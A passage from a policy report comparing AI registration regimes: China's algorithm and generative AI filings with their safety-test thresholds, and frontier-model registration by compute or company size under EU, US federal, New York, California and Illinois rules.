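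Sheehan and Du still saw a use for the register inside government. Before it existed, officials did not know which questions to ask, and even a basic outline of the important algorithms could show them where to demand more information. This depends on officials understanding what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of one meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

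Later researchers learned more from the register by counting entries than by reading them. The consultancy Trivium China gathered the CAC's published records on generative AI into one spreadsheet for its report *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. By April 2025 the spreadsheet held 3,739 records, including 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms and 505 entries from the newer filing for generative AI services. The records contained 2,353 company names, or roughly 2,000 companies after allowing for subsidiaries. The analysts used DeepSeek's model to sort the records by industry and checked 500 of the classifications. More than half of all records were for general-purpose or multimedia tools. Among specific industries, health and education had the most entries.

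The number of records a company has is a poor measure of what it can do. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 and the games company NetEase had 37, while DeepSeek, whose model had just startled the industry, had three. Some products also appear twice because the two filing systems overlap. PengCheng Mind, a model from a state laboratory in Shenzhen, has a filing number in each.

Another 971 records contained the words "large model". Trivium China suspects that most of these describe lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models such as DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. It could not confirm this because none of the published fields in its dataset identifies the underlying model. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find out which products a flaw in Qwen would affect.

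The largest analysis so far, Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, covers more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Qian used the generative AI filings to see who was developing and deploying models, and the deep synthesis filings to see what the leading companies were building. Private companies dominated both development and deployment, and five provinces accounted for over 80% of the activity. Qian built part of the dataset on Trivium's earlier work, so the two studies' similar findings on geography are not independent.

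Qian concludes that private companies, not the state, drive AI development in China. The records support this for products available to the public. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese AI as a whole because, as Qian acknowledges, the register leaves out military research and systems that organisations use internally, where the state might well play a larger part.

Subsidies also distort the counts, so a rise in entries may partly reflect higher payments. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for AI filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of other cities pay 500,000 yuan or more per filing. These rewards give companies a reason to file as many models as they can, and local officials can then cite the total as a measure of innovation. McKernon and colleagues had the opposite worry, that developers would avoid a register.

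The dates should be read with care because filings take two to five months to appear, and most new versions never do. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share one entry. Qian also examined deployments by state-affiliated bodies and found only three entries that resembled AI agents, one from a carmaker in which the state holds about 8%. Qian presumably identified them by their names and descriptions, since "agent" is not an algorithm type.

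### Several entries for one product, several products for one entry

A company must file a separate entry for each algorithm, even when one app uses several. If an app and a website use the same algorithm, the company can list both products in a single entry. By January 2023, one company already had 13 entries, according to 卢 and colleagues.

Youku's page has five entries for one video service: search, recommendations, illegal content, popular searches and a chat assistant that helps people find films. Amap's *高德算法原理说明* gives separate filing numbers for recommendations and search in its navigation app. Single entries also commonly cover several apps. In August 2022, ByteDance listed Douyin, Xigua Video and the news app Toutiao under one recommendation algorithm. Meituan's entry for assigning deliveries covers its food-ordering app and two courier apps.

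Filing by algorithm has advantages over the EU's register of whole systems. If researchers found that ByteDance's algorithm was recommending dangerous videos to teenagers, officials could see at once from its entry which other apps to examine. ByteDance also has to describe the algorithm only once, which should make contradictory descriptions less likely.

The drawback is that no entry describes the whole product. In Youku's chat assistant, for example, one language model turns a viewer's vague request into a structured query, Youku's search engine finds matching programmes, and a second language model turns the results into a conversational reply. One entry covers both language models, so a single registered "algorithm" can contain more than one model. The search engine appears to have its own entry. The assistant's entry mentions the search engine but doesn't give its filing number, and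 the search engine's entry doesn't mention the assistant. If Youku changed its search engine, the assistant might start recommending different films even though its own entry was still accurate.

Marta's travel app would have the same problem. Its hotel search and its language model could have separate filing numbers. The payment tool would probably have none, because payment doesn't fit any of the five types. Her €600 limit would not appear in the register.

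## Filing with official review: China's generative AI services

If Marta's travel app had a chat window open to the public in China, it would probably fall under a second regime. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have needed a separate filing, and officials examine the service before they approve the filing. Besides describing its algorithm, which is most of what the older register requires, a company has to test what its model writes.

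Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to release a chatbot, Lantern, that anyone in mainland China can use.

### Which services need a filing

Seven national agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) in July 2023. Under Article 2, the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff or a university that studies a model without releasing it.

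Article 17 limits the duty to services that meet the older register's test of public opinion and social mobilisation. These services must carry out a security assessment as well as file. Lantern would almost certainly meet the test because members of the public can talk to it about anything.

Lantern's company may also need algorithm filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, call this arrangement "dual filing" in *China Trends and Developments*. They give the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, and say the model goes through the new procedure while the other two go through the old one. In practice, though, some models appear in both registers.

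### The company's safety assessment

The company assesses Lantern itself. Article 17 mentions only "relevant state provisions"; the details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The T in the number marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a law does. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have little to show officials. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafters, so some of the companies that file also helped set the thresholds for passing.

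The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
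| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that is no help to the user | 20 |

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (CSET, 2025) describes standards of this kind as a response to the leadership's worry that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The list is broader than that, since most of the 31 risks would be familiar to a European regulator. The testing rules fit CSET's reading better, because they are strictest about the first group of risks. The company must compile a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. The list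 doesn't mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although officials could presumably treat either as terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws".

Besides the keywords, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk, and two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when Lantern refuses to answer. It should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. It then runs these checks:

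| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
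| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that Lantern should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that Lantern should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The test in the last row keeps a company from passing by training Lantern to refuse anything political, which would work very well on the other tests. The bank of questions that Lantern should answer has to cover China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", and Lantern has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

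The samples are large enough to distinguish a service slightly below the 90% threshold from one slightly above it. If 88% of Lantern's answers were acceptable, it would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 random questions. If 92% were acceptable, it would have about a 1% chance of failing.

A bigger weakness is that the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. If the bank holds 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. Lantern could get every one of those wrong, lose 2.5 percentage points and still pass. The company also writes its own questions, and it can make them easy or hard as long as it meets the minimum numbers.

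The company tests the model's raw answers, before any filter removes bad ones. The test is stricter than it looks, since users of the finished chatbot would see fewer bad answers than the score would lead one to expect. But the company checks only what the model writes, so the test would not cover an AI agent's actions, such as a payment or a deletion.

### From the provincial office to the national list

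Lantern's company submits its materials to the CAC's provincial office. According to the Guangzhou government's guide, that office forwards the filing to the national CAC, which publishes a number on its website once the service has passed.

Yin and colleagues list what companies must disclose through the two filings, including their risk management, data protection, technical documentation, record keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and content moderation. Bit Wise reported that officials also test the model themselves. This makes it riskier for a company to fill its question bank with easy questions, because a harder test by the CAC would show that its score was inflated.

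Yin and colleagues report that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure, which are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require. If Lantern ran on servers in Singapore, its company should expect more questions from the CAC.

The public learns little from the result. When Apple obtained a filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, the news report *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (快科技, 2026) gave the date as 8 July 2026 and a filing number beginning with "Shanghai". The filer was Apple's technology development company in Shanghai. The CAC's notices don't include test scores.

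### A filing that works like a licence

Officials call the procedure *beian*, or "putting on file". The Interim Measures distinguish it from a permit. Article 17 covers "formalities for the filing, modification, or canceling of filings", while Article 23 requires providers to obtain an administrative permit wherever another law demands one. Article 17 also refers to the 2022 algorithm rules, which allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch. From these texts alone, a reader might conclude that Lantern could launch on a Monday and file the following week.

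Lantern could not safely launch without filing. Chinese companies must complete the filing before they offer a generative AI service to the public, according to the news article *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (凤凰网, 2026). Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. App stores also check compliance before they list a service. Without a filing number, Lantern would have trouble reaching users, and the CAC could take it down at any time if it did reach them.

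Distributors have talked about licences from the start. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. It told the developers that they lacked the licence they needed to operate in China, according to an August 2023 analysis by 解 and colleagues. The operator cited the older rules on deep synthesis and a permit from the industry ministry, so the episode is weak evidence about the CAC's procedure, but it shows that a company with a lot to lose preferred to treat the rules as a licensing system.

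MERICS is right to describe the procedure as de facto licensing for public chatbots, because officials decide before launch and can refuse, and a company that launches anyway risks losing its product. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules, which may be one reason the agencies call the procedure "filing".

Whether the process is called a filing or a licence matters to Lantern's company, because licence applicants can usually expect a deadline and reasons for a refusal. The 2022 algorithm rules provide for both, and Article 17 applies those rules to generative AI services. But filings take months to appear, rather than the 30 working days set in the rules, so the company faces the delay of a licensing system and can't count on the safeguards.

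The regime is narrower than a general licence for AI. A company needs nothing from the CAC to train a model or use one internally, and it can often avoid the full procedure by building on a model that someone else has filed.

### Registering an application that uses a filed model

Suppose a second company, in Shanghai, makes a recipe app called Pantry, which has no model of its own. When a user asks what to cook with two eggs and a leek, Pantry sends the question to Lantern's model through a programming interface (API) and displays the reply.

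Pantry needs only a registration (*dengji*), which the local CAC office handles without a review by the national office. This is apparently because officials have already examined the part most likely to produce forbidden content. Regulators would struggle to test every recipe app as thoroughly as a new language model.

This route is especially useful to foreign companies. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) says that a product that directly uses a filed model will probably need only the registration, and explains how to design a Chinese version around such a model. Sabio's firm, AppInChina, helps foreign developers enter the market and has an interest in making entry sound manageable, but the CAC describes the route the same way. A foreign app built on a model with no Chinese filing would have to switch to a filed model or go through the full procedure.

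Apple's case shows that using a Chinese model does not always lead to the lighter route. Alibaba has announced that its Qwen model will be part of Apple Intelligence in China, yet Apple obtained a full filing. This may be because Apple had trained its own language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report cited by 凤凰网. An app that only calls Qwen can rely on Alibaba's filing, but Apple's own model would need a separate filing.

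For an ordinary app like Pantry, the two procedures produce a record with two layers:

| | Lantern | Pantry |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Filing | Registration |
| Who handles it | Provincial CAC office, then national CAC | Local CAC office |
| What it covers | The model and the chatbot built on it | An application that calls the model |
| Number | Filing number | Launch number |
| What users should see | Lantern's name and filing number | The name of Lantern's model, with a filing or launch number |

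The last row connects the layers. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026), tells companies to display the model's name and a number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. If Pantry recommended a poisonous mushroom, a user could find Lantern's name in the app, look it up on the CAC's list and learn that a company in Guangzhou was responsible for the model.

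Going from the model to its applications is much harder. If researchers found that Lantern often misidentified mushrooms, they would want a list of every app that used it. The public records that Trivium China collected lack that information, so outsiders would have to open the apps one at a time. The local offices are better placed because they need to know which model an app calls to decide whether it qualifies for registration.

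Peking University asks its staff and students to register their own AI projects, and its form shows that a few fields would be enough to record the connection properly. Anyone who has adapted an existing model must give its name and website, whether it comes from China or abroad, and whether they use it under a commercial agreement or an open-source licence. They must also state whether the model has been filed and, if so, by whom, when, and under what number. A national list with these fields would let the researchers find Pantry in a few seconds.

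The national standard is less strict than the CAC's notice on this point. It advises companies to disclose which foundation model they use, meaning the general model a product is built on, but this disclosure is optional in the assessment. Pantry's owner could therefore meet the standard without naming Lantern and still breach the notice.

### Growth in the two lists

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed a filing, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The number had more than doubled by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from the CAC's notices, issued every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative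 AI services* (2026) summarises the first notice. The business newspaper 第一财经 reported the totals for June and August in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), respectively.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 第一财经 |
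| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Local offices registered 357 applications between July and October 2026, more than the 330 they registered in all of 2025. Companies may be finding it easier to build on a filed model than to file their own, as one would expect when good models become cheap to rent. Local offices may also have started pressing app owners harder to register. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

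The filings have become more varied. The 133 from September and October include three services that run on phones and one "anthropomorphic" service, which imitates a person. China issued separate rules for such services in 2026. Yin and colleagues report that an AI companion with a million registered users now needs a CAC security assessment.

Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications, according to *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). Those applications would be about a third of all registrations by MLex's count.

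The CAC's totals are better read as a count of procedures companies have completed than as a count of services still running. Throughout 2026, each new total equals the previous one plus the additions, with nothing subtracted. Article 17 provides for cancelling a filing, and it would be surprising if none of more than a thousand chatbots had closed. A researcher who used the totals to measure the size of the Chinese market would probably overestimate it.

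### Time, cost and refusals

The tests alone would not take Lantern's company months. Under the requirements in the table above, people must check at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 questions about refusals. Two further checks for personal information add 8,000 items. At a minute each, these checks would take one person about six weeks, and a small team could finish them in a few days.

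Other requirements are likely to cost more. If a company prepares examples to teach its model safe behaviour, a second person has to approve every one. The number of staff monitoring the service after launch has to match the service's size. If the first round of tests goes badly, the company may have to clean its data or retrain the model. The Interim Measures set no filing fee, and local subsidies for filings could cover a good part of a small company's expenses.

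Companies therefore probably spend most of the two to five months that Qian reports preparing documents, making corrections and waiting for officials. Apple's experience is consistent with this. Its July filing covered only iPhones, and Shanghai's CAC office announced the extension to iPads and Mac laptops on 9 November. If Apple applied for the extension only after the first filing, it waited four months at most, even though officials already knew the service.

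Refusals are harder to study because the CAC announces only the services that succeed. Its notices don't include the number of applications, rejections or withdrawals, so outsiders can't calculate how often it refuses a service. Even an official rejection rate could understate how strict the review is, because companies may withdraw or revise weak applications before the CAC formally refuses them.

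It is also uncertain how closely companies keep to the standard once they have their number. CSET doubts that Chinese companies will follow the stricter parts, because they compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### When the model changes beneath an application

Lantern's company will want to replace its model too, perhaps within months. If it puts a new version behind the same programming interface, Pantry's code and the name on its details page stay the same, but the app now gives answers from a model that officials may never have tested.

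The national standard requires Lantern's company to have a procedure for reassessing the model after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important". The company does the reassessment itself. Article 17 mentions modifying a filing, but the Interim Measures don't specify how large a change must be before a company has to do so. The CAC's short description of the lighter route also doesn't specify whether Pantry's owner has to do anything.

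The CAC's figures support Qian's finding that most new versions never reach the record. In September and October 2026, the CAC had more than 1,100 services on its list but reported only one changed entry, and it didn't explain the change. Companies must have updated the models behind far more than one of those services in that time. A filing is effectively attached to a product's name, and the model behind that name can change.

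Pantry's owner can also cause a mismatch by switching models. If the owner replaces Lantern with Qwen, the main harm is that the app shows the wrong model name until someone corrects it, since officials have reviewed both models. Switching to a model with no filing is more serious, because Pantry would no longer qualify for the lighter route. That switch might take a developer ten minutes, and users might not notice it. The local office would have to test the app or inspect its traffic to find out.

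Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, is a harder case. The CAC reserves registration for applications that "directly" call a filed model. If Pantry's owner fine-tuned Lantern on 50,000 recipes, the result would be partly a new model, and further training can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The owner could argue that the model was still Lantern and that Pantry needed only registration, but a cautious owner would ask the local office whether it now needed a full filing.

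Even an unchanged model can behave differently inside another product. Lantern passed its tests as a general chatbot, but Pantry's owner might instruct it to play a rude chef who never refuses a request. Lantern's 90% score would be a poor guide to how the chef behaves.

Apple had to extend its entry when it brought Apple Intelligence to the iPad and the Mac. Officials could easily see that change because a new device is public and has a name. Lantern's company could replace the entire model behind Pantry without any change visible to officials.

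## Registration by training compute or company size: frontier models and their developers

China's filing systems and the EU database record products that people can use or buy. They contain little information about who is training the most powerful AI models, because a company can train a model for months, and use it internally for longer, before selling anything based on it. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have tried to close this gap with duties that depend on the size of the model or its developer.

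### Two designs for a register of models

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registries for large AI models in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. At the time, only the companies knew what they were building, and they could only guess what their rivals had. Each country would register generative models close to or slightly above GPT-4 in size and capabilities. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not have to hand over the model or the data.

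For the United States, they suggested an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the government start without new legislation.

A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover far more developers than the few Hadfield and colleagues had in mind, because anyone can download models that outperform GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues, who published a more detailed design in September 2024, avoided naming a model. They wanted a threshold above every model then in use but low enough to cover the next generation, which means somebody has to keep updating it.

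Their entries would also contain much more information. Each would identify the developer, describe the model's functions and architecture, and state its number of parameters and whether it was open-source. It would list the computing power, hardware and data used in training, and cover security, test results and how the developer monitored the model after release. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to have most of this on record already, so the main extra work would be reporting it.

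Developers would register a model before releasing it. To limit paperwork, they could group related models into a family and maintain full information only for the most capable member in each area the registry measured. If a company sold a large model and two cheaper versions, and the large one was best in every area, it would keep one full entry. This is sensible for tracking what AI can do but less helpful after an accident, since a cheaper version might have caused it.

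McKernon and colleagues proposed enforcing registration mainly through checks by business customers, with fines as a backup. The details of each entry would be largely confidential, so customers would need either a public list of names or proof of registration from the developer. In the 2023 proposal, customers would ask the developer for proof.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, but a model's exact capabilities can't be known before it is trained, while developers can estimate compute in advance because they have to book the chips.

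The usual estimate for a language model is six operations for every parameter and every token. A parameter is an adjustable number in the network, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta gives the figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

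6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

An official could use the hardware field in McKernon and colleagues' design to check the reported compute total. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, the training would take about ten weeks without interruptions. If a developer reported the same total but had kept that many chips busy for a year, the official could ask what else the developer had been training.

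Llama 3.1 falls between the main legal thresholds. European Commission guidelines set the lowest one, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* summarises them.

| Training compute | What it identifies | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | In the EU, a general-purpose model, if it can also generate language | Far above |
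| 10^25 operations | In the EU, a general-purpose model presumed to have systemic risk | Almost four times the threshold |
| 10^26 operations | A frontier model in New York and California; also the main threshold in the 2023 US executive order | Less than half the threshold |

Meta's 16,000 chips would have needed about six months to reach the US training-compute threshold. Under that threshold, Meta would not have had to tell US officials about one of the largest publicly downloadable models of 2024.

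Compute thresholds also miss capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek's V3, on which its R1 system is built, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute.

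A lower threshold would cover more such models, along with many that pose little danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford such runs, and the threshold will no longer single out the most advanced models unless the Commission uses its power to change it. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, convened outside experts on this problem and published six reports, including one on compute thresholds.

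### Reporting to Washington

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first American attempt to collect such information. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so Hadfield and colleagues were right that the government could begin without Congress.

A company had to report a model above 10^26 operations as soon as it intended to develop one. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The company had to tell the government about its training plans, its security against theft, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. The order also covered anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, so officials could learn about the hardware before a developer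 had trained anything on it.

These reports went to the government, and the order did not create a public list. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect them every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty, which rested on a president's signature alone, had lasted less than fifteen months.

### Notifying the European Commission

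In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have made developers register details of their models in a public database. The final Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission, which must then publish a list of models.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

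Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. A company that started training a model like Llama 3.1 today on the same 16,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days. If it had never done the calculation, it would have until about day 32 to notify. But a company that planned a ten-week run would know from the start that it would pass the threshold. On a strict reading, its two weeks would begin when it settled the plan, and it should notify the Commission before the model is half trained.

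A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's test results and number of business users. DeepSeek's V3 could therefore come under the rules, but officials would have to find it and justify designating it themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, with new and detailed reasons.

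The same article requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version, and the Commission does not appear to have published one by December 2026. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. A current list would have provided at least part of that information.

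The Commission has been more active with its other powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A regulator can evidently supervise a small number of well-known companies without a public list, so the list would matter more to outsiders and national authorities.

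Article 52 doesn't specify what the list must contain beyond the models, so it could contain only their names. The list also wouldn't be linked to the EU database of high-risk systems. Shortlist's entry in that database doesn't name its model, so a rejected candidate couldn't find out whether the model was on the list.

### New York's register of large developers

New York will register companies under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

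The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only "large frontier developers" to register. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, a company that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $900 million last year would have to register. The original law identified large developers by their spending on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change to revenue as a narrowing of the law's scope.

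The total includes any fine-tuning or other further training that Halyard applies to an existing model, so Halyard couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting one long run into stages. Whether a person counts as a frontier developer also depends on how much compute that person has used. A small company that downloaded Halyard's model and adapted it with a few days of training would probably not become a frontier developer, even if the model it sold had taken far more than 10^26 operations to build.

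Halyard may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This sounds like a licence, but the law doesn't mention approval or give officials a ground for refusing a complete statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the contents:

| What a large developer files | What this means for Halyard |
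|---|---|
| Its identity and every name it does business under | "Halyard" and any brand names |
| Its main address and each office in New York State | San Francisco and Manhattan |
| Its owners | Everyone who holds at least 5% now, and former holders of 5% from the past five years |
| Three contacts, the first of whom answers official inquiries | Names and contact details |

If Halyard or its ultimate parent were listed on a stock exchange, it would have to name only owners of 50% or more, and most large listed companies have no such shareholder. The form has no field for Halyard's models. It covers the company's ownership in more detail than its products, perhaps because the office that runs the register belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

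The public will see a list of the large developers that have filed. The law forbids the office to publish the contact details but doesn't specify whether the owners' names should appear. The list will therefore show each developer's name, such as "Halyard", and perhaps nothing else.

Halyard must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information Halyard reported changes materially. Halyard would probably have to file again if an investor bought 6% of the company, but would not have to if it released a model ten times as powerful, because the statement did not mention the previous model.

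New York does require information about models, but developers publish it on their own websites. When Halyard releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. It must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two documents cover some of the fields that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register:

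| Field in McKernon and colleagues' design | Where it appears under New York's law |
|---|---|
| Developer | Register |
| Functions of the model | Transparency report, as intended uses and restrictions |
| Test results | Transparency report, as summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Security | Framework, for model weights that the company has not released |
| Monitoring after release | Framework, in part: how the company finds and handles serious incidents |
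| Open-source status, parameters, training compute, training data, architecture and hardware | Not required |

The transparency report also gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, and a way to contact the developer. Someone could assemble a fairly good register of models by visiting the website of each company on New York's list. This would take some work, because the law lets a company put the information inside a longer document and sets no common format. They also couldn't check whether a developer missing from the list belonged on it, since nobody has to publish training compute or file it with the state.

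The office could improve on this without a new law. A disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could probably use these powers to ask for a list of each developer's frontier models, with links to the transparency reports.

After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports much larger fines of up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations. The attorney general can seek these from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes certain false statements,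 doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. A missing disclosure statement might count as failure to submit a required document, but the law sets the daily fine specifically for registration.

New York is still hiring staff to run the registration scheme. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first full-time appointment in September. The registration portal opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registered companies will pay for the office, and because there may be only a handful of them, each will fund a noticeable part of its own supervisor's budget.

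### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes most of these duties without a register. Davis Polk reports that Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. Halyard would have to publish a framework and transparency reports in both states. It would also have to report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and to New York's new office within 72 hours.

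SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, so California has no official list of the companies the law covers. An official who wanted one would have to work out which companies had passed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. This is manageable while the leading developers are well known, but it would be harder if a company that avoided publicity crossed both thresholds, and that company would be the most important one to find. The National Law Review treats New York's dedicated office as a main difference between the two laws.

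Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, appears to follow California in relying on published frameworks and incident reports rather than a register. Its most distinctive requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as a first among the states. An audit does more to ensure accuracy than a register entry, because an auditor could check whether Halyard follows its framework, while New York's form relies on what Halyard reports about itself.

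### Whether to register the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules for the most powerful AI should apply to the large businesses that develop it, and that these businesses could be identified by their spending on AI research and development. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in June 2025, two years after it published the proposal for a register of models.

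One attraction of registering companies is that many of the dangers come from how they work. If a developer guards its weights badly, thieves could steal any of its models, so separate security rules for each model in the same data centre would make little sense. If its staff let an unreleased model write code with little supervision, the harm could occur before there is a product to register. New York's framework covers both security and internal use.

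Companies are also easier to count than models. A developer may release several models in a year and change each of them many times, and officials would have to decide which changes produced a new model. The developer's name and address will probably stay the same from one year to the next. Under a spending or revenue test, small firms and university laboratories also wouldn't have to prove that their models are harmless.

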